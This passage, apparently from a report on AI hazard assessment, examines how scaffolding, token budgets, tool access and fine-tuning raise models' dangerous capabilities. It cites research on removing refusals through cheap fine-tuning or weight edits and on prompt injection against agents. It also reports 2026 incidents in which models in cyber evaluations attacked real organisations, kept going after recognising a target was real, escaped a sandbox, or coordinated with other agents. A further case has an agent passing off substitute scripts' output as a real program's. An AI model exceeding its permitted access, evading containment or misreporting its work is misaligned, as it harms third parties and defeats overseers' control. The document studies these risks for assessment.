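The researchers ran no experiments themselves and relied on published data. Often the data showed only that a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives only a lower bound on the gain. They estimated that one search scaffold improved results on a question-answering test as much as increasing training compute by a factor of about 400. They called this figure very uncertain because they had only two data points for the effect of training compute. They also could not say how much several enhancements would help when combined, or whether the gains grow or shrink as models get larger.

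A more basic limit is that the measure can't be applied to tasks the bare model can't do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment. Enhancements that make such tasks possible may matter most for a hazard tier. The figures also cover only models from 2023 and earlier, so they're weak evidence of how large the gains are today.

### Experiments on hacking exercises

Newer experiments measure the gains directly, many of them using capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Finding the flag confirms that an attempt has worked, so these tests favour methods that rely on repeated attempts.

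Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested models on InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark of high-school difficulty, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). With a scaffold modelled on the benchmark's original one, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one try and 43 in ten tries. The researchers then gave the model its full history, more turns and more preinstalled software, had it reason before each command, and added a planning step. With these changes, it solved 79 tasks in five tries. When a different model, o1-preview, wrote the plans, the total rose to 81, or 95%, which is the paper's headline figure.

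So the same weights went from solving 43 tasks to solving 79, with half as many tries. To see what had helped, the researchers removed one part of the best version at a time. It solved 78 tasks without the planning step and 78 without the extra software. Of the changes to the scaffold, removing a feature that helps the model format its commands correctly lowered the score most, to 73, so some of GPT-4o's apparent weakness at hacking had been trouble with formatting.

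The paper compares its 95% with the 29% that Google DeepMind reported earlier, but DeepMind tested a different model, Gemini 1.0, so the gap isn't all due to elicitation. Some answers may also have been in the training data. The agent occasionally produced flags that belonged to other tasks, and when the researchers told it to submit flags without doing the work, it got nine right. But memorised answers would have helped under the first scaffold too, so they can't easily explain the rise from 43 to 79.

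Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could achieve on a small budget. They allowed eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. With the basic scaffold, it succeeded on 58% of single tries.

The hypothetical attacker could not use human expertise or a stronger model, but could improve the model's results in five ways: more tries, more rounds within a try, a better prompt, a better scaffold, and further training on the model's own successes. Within the budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite the task prompt before the next one. This took one extra query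 per try and worked better than simply trying again.

Part of that gain comes from how success is measured. The 58% is the success rate for a single try, while the higher figure is the rate of succeeding at least once in a series of tries. The comparison is fair if the attacker can always start afresh, for example on a private copy of a program. But some targets, such as an account that locks after a few failures, force the attacker to prepare in advance and get it right the first time. Wei and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which only improvements to the single-try rate count. The remaining options include redesigning the scaffold and training the model further, which take a lot of computing for an attacker on a small budget.

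More tries and more rounds brought diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating one command. Wei and colleagues recommend that assessors keep raising the number of tries and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. They report that OpenAI allowed 12 tries in its tests of o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic allowed 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that neither company varied any of the other four options.

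A developer could also pay outsiders to look for better scaffolds. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened AI tracks at two hacking contests. AI teams finished in the top 5% of one with 400 teams and the top 10% of one with 8,000, and the bounties totaled $7,500. The contests did not hold the model fixed, so they can't show how much any one model improved. But they suggest that paying outsiders to check a company's own elicitation would cost very little compared with the rest of an assessment.

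According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Turtayev and colleagues cite a case in which Google's security team Project Zero redesigned the agent for a hacking benchmark made by Meta, and scores on two parts of the benchmark rose from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%.

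### Larger token budgets

Assessors usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has spent much of 2026 testing what models can do with higher caps. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests with the company Irregular, in which models could use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run with the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

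Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the next tier began at 20%, the model would reach it at about 14 million tokens at that rate, but an assessor who had stopped at 2 million would have reported that it was well below the threshold.

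McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, checked whether this holds in other fields. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, and compared scores at the budgets testers typically use with scores at larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
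| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two programming benchmarks gained little, partly because testers already give models generous budgets on them. HealthBench is the real exception, since using more than 600 times the tokens made almost no difference. The researchers analysed the cyber tests separately. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they hit the 50-million-token cap.

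The researchers also compared ways to spend a fixed budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs. The ten-run figures count a question as solved if any run succeeds, so achieving the large gain on the exam in practice would still require knowing which answer to trust, the problem described earlier.

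Token caps matter more for newer models, which make better use of extra tokens. AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An assessor who keeps the same cap for each generation of models will therefore tend to underestimate each new model by more than the last.

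Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may matter most for severe harm. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

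Assessors still have a reason to keep a low cap. According to AISI, without the 2.5-million limit, models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The cap lets assessors compare models with each other and with last year's. But a tier decision requires knowing the best score a determined user could get.

All the AISI results come from fairly simple scaffolds, and McFadyen and colleagues call their own results a conservative lower bound. Changing the scaffold can have a larger effect than any in the table above, as happened with one model in September.

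### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must work out by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the day the model came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

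The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's models. With it, Astra keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
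| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score on the Standard harness but hardly affected it on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

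OpenAI had offered an explanation for such gaps before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that benchmarks should use the settings that customers get in its own products.

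At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW objected that people were comparing this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. TNW also argued that an assembled system had scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize took neither side, saying that the two harnesses measure different things. It promised to publish both results in future and declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence.

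Both scores are values of C(w, e) for the same weights. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, but 99.9% would be the better one for setting a hazard tier because, as TNW notes, any developer can call the features in the adapter. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80%, an assessor who used only the Standard harness would have placed Astra a tier too low on the day of its release. The gap might be a different size on such a test, since ARC-AGI-3 consists of closed games with fixed rules, where success depends mostly on remembering what you have learned.

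Outside assessors could easily make this mistake. OpenAI's staff say they had already traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. An independent assessor may not know which settings a model was built for unless the developer explains them.

Sometimes someone other than the developer finds a better scaffold. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's model. The chip maker NVIDIA has since claimed 100% for the same model in its own agent system. That figure is self-reported, and NVIDIA credits the whole system, including its use of tools, so scaffolding alone may not account for the gain.

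## How does access to tools and systems change the hazard?

A model can become more hazardous without getting better at any task, because someone has connected it to more systems. This differs from the effect of a better scaffold, which can raise a model's score while the model stays connected to the same systems.

Skill here means how well a model does a task when it has everything the task requires. Access means which websites, computers, accounts and people the model's output can reach, for how long, and through how many copies at once. An assessor can separate the two by testing the model on a closed replica of the real target. If a new tool raises the model's score on the replica, the tool has added to C(w, e), the measured capability. If the score stays the same but the model can now reach the real target, only access has changed. A password for a live database adds only access. A browser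 can add both skill and access, since a model can use it to look up a fact it doesn't know and to write to a stranger.

### How access shortens the path to harm

A tier is meant to grade a path to harm, the steps between someone's intention and the damage. If a model can only write text, a person has to carry out every step outside the chat window, and that person's ignorance, slowness or second thoughts limit the damage. With access to tools and systems, the model can carry out some of those steps itself, and others become unnecessary.

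In an invented example, stealing a company's files takes three steps. A model has a 20% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then finding an administrator's password, and a 90% chance of then copying the files. If the steps are independent, the theft succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. An employee then connects the same model to the network and gives it the administrator's password so that it can tidy up the file store. If an outsider gains control of the model, only the last step remains, and the chance of theft is 90%. The model has not become better at breaking into networks, so a test of that skill would give the same score as before.

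An outsider can gain control of a model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI tested this on ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model resisted 67% of injections that told it to fetch private data and send it out, while an earlier browsing product built on the model o3 resisted 75%. These figures exclude the effect of the product's filters. OpenAI also warned that the consequences could be worse than for previous launches, because ChatGPT agent had more tools available at once.

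The other kinds of access affect different steps toward harm. A browser lets the model find scattered information for the user, which matters for a biology tier based on how much a novice gains. A terminal lets the model run and fix its own code, so the user no longer needs to know how. A network connection determines whose computers a mistake can affect.

Long unattended runs remove chances for a person to notice a problem and stop it. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before it sent an email or bought anything, and it paused on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Without those checks, the same model could do more damage before anyone intervened. Running many copies of a model can also increase the scale of harm without making the model more skilled. A thousand copies of a model that is mediocre at fraud can try to defraud a thousand people at once.

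### Why ChatGPT agent moved up a tier

In July 2025, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the test for that tier. It based the decision partly on a small improvement over earlier models that were "already on the cusp" of High. OpenAI argued that recent gains could together carry a model over the threshold, even though each might look minor. The FAA counts earlier changes to an aircraft for much the same reason.

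ChatGPT agent differed in both weights and tools from o3, which OpenAI had released in April. It ran on a new model from the same family and had a remote browser it could operate by sight, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. o3 could already search the web, run Python and read files, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). OpenAI rated o3 below High in all three tracked areas, but warned that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats.

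If tools explain the improvement, the new model should have beaten o3 mainly on tasks where tools help. The results fit that fairly well:

| Test | Role of tools | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 biology questions that depend on searching the literature | Large | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 |
| 15 hard virology questions | Small | Both did badly |
| Hacking challenges | Same tools for both, no browsing | About equal |
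| Replicating AI research papers | Browsing gave no gain | About equal |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the two biology tests. It concluded that the agent was better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, and roughly as good on the rest. But ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent.

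An accident during testing also suggests that tools raised ChatGPT agent's scores. While SecureBio was working through two other sets of questions, the product's behaviour apparently changed. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after one short step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on those questions. But the model was also thinking for less time, so the loss of tools may not explain the whole drop.

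Other results suggest that the tools added less capability than their number implies. Seven outside experts found the agent close to a specialist on knowledge questions but weaker on tasks that required operating software. In one of SecureBio's tests, it failed to install a biological design program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Browsing can also inflate a score by letting a model find the answers online. OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%, but later lowered the figure after removing additional contaminated results.

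The hacking results can't show whether the product had become more dangerous in that field. OpenAI gave each model the same hacking tools and focused on runs without browsing. That is the right way to compare the models' skill, but it can't detect a hazard that comes from connecting a product to more tools and systems.

The timing of the new tier probably had more to do with the general trend than with the tools. A month before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. In August, OpenAI gave the same precautionary rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next general model. Tool use seems to explain much of the small gain over o3 in biology, but o3 had already come most of the way to the threshold. OpenAI could have checked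 this most cleanly by running o3's weights inside the new product on the biology tests, but its card reports no such run.

### Test environments with an open connection

Several incidents in 2026 better isolate the effect of access. They happened in hacking exercises, where developers and assessors ask a model to break into a simulated network. An action that correctly solves the exercise becomes an attack if the model takes it outside the simulation.

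In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first. They got in with basic, well-known methods and found no complex vulnerabilities. In one case, a model published a malicious program, and 15 outside computers ran it within about an hour.

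The three break-ins took no more skill than the assessors already knew about. On a closed network, all three would have failed or been harmless. But an open connection doesn't usually lead to an attack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents.

The models' conduct mattered too. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

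AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation, with seven models, in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that its agents could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had switched off the developers' classifiers for the same reason. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

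Every run had the open connection, so the totals give some idea of how much depended on the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The percentages need careful interpretation because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, which may have pushed the agents towards other routes. AISI had set up the runs as separate tests, but the open internet allowed agents to affect each other's runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

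AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A level of access that is safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor, so an assessment can go out of date when either the model or its access changes.

A skilled model can sometimes also gain access that nobody gave it. In the case that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that can do this may get past a sealed network, so assessors can no longer assume that they alone control its access.

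### Weights, product or deployment?

If hazard depends on access, it matters what the tier applies to. OpenAI wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High, which could mean the new weights, the product built on them or the way people would use it.

One example is Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos releases, which have the same weights but different safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and initially offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September.

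According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company judged the biology tier once, on Mythos 5.1, and then set the safeguards for each version. The public version kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, while vetted life scientists could get looser ones. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lets even public users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it blocks other risky work more broadly than it thinks strictly necessary.

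The argument for grading a model's weights is that everything added to them can be removed. A thief who copied the files behind Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1, without any classifiers, so the files need security suited to the more dangerous version. A grade for the weights also covers products that nobody has designed yet. But it doesn't account for the access a model gains when an employee hands over a password. It also doesn't measure the weights alone, since the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally had web search and research tools.

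An advantage of grading the product is that people use it with its safeguards in place. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, the seven experts used a version that rarely refused and saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience. OpenAI also had people without a background in biosafety take two biology quizzes each, one with only search engines and similar resources and one with the safeguarded product. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it, and on the other, 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The study could detect only a large effect. A tier based on the quizzes would be lower than one based on the experts' judgment, and it would be right only while the safeguards held.

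Product names are also an unreliable basis for a hazard tier. Anthropic's card uses "Mythos 5.1" for both a release with looser safeguards and a test version with none. A tier based on the product would also have missed the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, because the models were running in configurations that weren't for sale. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three cases.

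A deployment is one model in one setting, with particular connections, users and supervision. Of the three approaches, grading deployments is the most similar to the use of safety integrity levels, which are assigned to a function in a particular plant. It is also the only one that counts opening a network connection as a change. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this. OpenAI sets its thresholds on a model's capability but judges the likelihood of severe harm "in the context of deployment". Anthropic refers to a "capability or usage threshold", and after the summer's incidents it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

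Deployments are hard to grade because there are so many of them. Most belong to customers, who may connect the model to another tool or system at any time without telling the developer. Even AISI and Anthropic, which test models professionally, misjudged their own deployments.

It may be better to split the job of assessing hazard between the developer and whoever connects the model to tools or systems. The developer could grade the weights using the strongest tools it can assemble, without lowering the grade for any safeguards. Anyone who connects the model to a tool or system would then have to justify doing so in light of that grade. Anthropic already does something close to the developer's part with Fable and Mythos. The duty to justify connections is newer. AISI allowed internet access by default in its cyber tests and began requiring a justification only after the incident.

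## What can fine-tuning add or remove?

Fine-tuning, unlike a new tool or scaffold, changes a model's weights. It can raise the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by stopping the model from refusing, which exposes abilities it already had, or by giving it new ones.

Suppose a test has 100 dangerous questions, and a model knows the answers to 40 but refuses to answer any, so it scores 0. Training it to comply raises its score to 40, and teaching it 10 more answers raises its score to 50. Only the last 10 points are new capability. An assessor who tested the public version would have reported 0, even though almost anyone could bring the model to 40. Testing a version that rarely refuses would have shown the 40 from the start.

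### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model to behave well, which includes refusing some requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, relays the argument that this safety training is often a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. If so, the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who wants to undo the safety training only has to change whether the model answers.

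The mathematics of fine-tuning is the same in both cases. The trainer supplies pairs of requests uᵢ and desired answers aᵢ, and looks for the change in weights Δw that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; w + Δw).

Fine-tuning makes the desired answers more probable. The number of training pairs needed depends on how much of the answer the original weights already contain.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that were not in the examples. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. Ten examples with no openly toxic content had much the same effect, so a provider could not rely on screening customers' data for harmful text.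 Ordinary training data also weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

Those were 2023 models, but hosted services remained vulnerable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune could still lose their safeguards entirely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, was safer on average after training on ordinary data, though the estimates varied a lot. OpenAI's logs showed that a safety check had been run. OpenAI seems to have dealt with much of the accidental damage from fine-tuning, but a customer could still remove the safeguards deliberately.

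A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, so the set of reachable pairs R(t) will shrink gradually.

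Developers of open models can't recall a file once it is published, as CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, points out. Users can then remove a model's ability to refuse without any training examples, using free software that edits the weights directly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 models altered this way on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Financial Times journalists removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The creator of the tool they used claims that models made with it have been downloaded 13 million times.

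Removing refusals usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert spent less than $500 on computing and about 10 hours of work to cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%, and the model appeared to keep nearly all its capabilities.

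Download counts are a poor measure of harm, since many people want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the episode and quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless".

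An assessor should probably ignore refusals when rating an open-weight model. Refusals still protect the public version of a hosted model, but they are a poor guide to what the model can do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed models when it compared their hacking abilities with those of Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model.

### What it takes to add a capability

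An outsider who wants to teach a model to do something new needs suitable data, a way to grade its attempts and a base model that is already fairly close to being able to do it. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for improving reasoning, the trainer grades the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The base model matters because if it never succeeds, there may be no better attempts to favour.

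If the trainer allows 16 independent attempts per task, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 1.6% chance. Partial credit for good intermediate steps can help, but someone has to recognise those steps, which again is easier in programming than in biology.

A small amount of training can add a lot to a good base model. In an article co-written with people at Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at high reasoning effort. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's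 pretraining.

If OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining, the model would have improved very little. On the earlier invented scale, where ten times the compute adds 10 points, 10% more compute adds 0.4 points. The reasoning training and the longer thinking it allowed added 29 points. This is a problem for any rule that judges a modification by its compute, as the EU's guidance on modified models does.

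OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the compute figure is Epoch AI's best guess. o1 also runs for longer before it answers, so some of the gain comes from inference compute, although the model needs the training to make use of the extra time. Such training can also take more compute than this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

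More importantly, developers made both of these improvements themselves. OpenAI had the weights of a leading model, a large stock of training tasks and staff who knew how to run the training. An outsider who downloads an open-weight model gets only the weights. The comparison shows that a model can improve a lot after pretraining, but not that an outsider could achieve this. Once a developer has done the reasoning training itself, others may have less left to add.

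### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its open reasoning model, in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous an outsider could make the model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what an attacker could make it do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the model's two versions, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

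OpenAI imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To play this attacker, OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers would have.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss in two steps. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI research, OpenAI's third tracked area, because gpt-oss was far from the High level in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

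For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including a set they built to improve its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures. They compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio ran further tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
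|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

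Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This was clearest on the long-answer test, where the public model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. Even after the targeted training, the model fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures.

Fine-tuning added very little to gpt-oss's cybersecurity ability. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back a professional-level set for the final test. Its score on that set rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so the anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove, and the browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from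 general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts or picking the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers also estimated how far plain repetition could go. They used the formula

chance of success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one try. If α is 1, the tries are independent, as in the earlier example of fifty tries at 5%. A smaller α makes each further try count for less. By their estimate, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That is practical mainly against a private copy of the target.

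OpenAI concluded from its fine-tuning tests that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. The tests contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The gpt-oss model card reports that the unmodified model was below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in all three tracked areas, and that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests.

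Wallace and colleagues admit that a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They used simple scaffolds with a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have improved results by letting a model delegate work to sub-agents. GPT-4o's rise from 43 to 79 solved hacking tasks, described earlier, suggests that a better scaffold might have mattered more than the extra training. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, as an attacker could try to do with more pretraining.

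The comparisons were also noisy, with margins of error several points wide on some tests. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. That would exaggerate how much gpt-oss adds to the existing risk. The simple scaffolds would have the opposite effect, making gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at the added risk, because a series of open releases could reach High even if no single release made a clear jump.

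METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI only partly met it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

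Without knowing the threshold T, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much safety margin the fine-tuned model had left. The comparison with o3 is not very reassuring either, because o3 was already near High and, as METR notes, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

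That example may show the most realistic way for an outsider to raise an open model's tier. The start-up would have the data, the expertise and a legitimate reason to use them, and it might not realise it had made the model more dangerous. Anyone could then download the result and strip the refusals in minutes. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that dangerous skills could be a by-product of training for general science.

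The study is also a poor guide to newer open models. gpt-oss did badly at hacking mainly because it lacked general skill at long tasks, and a stronger model might gain more hacking skill from the same training. CBS News reports that, according to Moonshot, Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks.

### Making a capability harder to add

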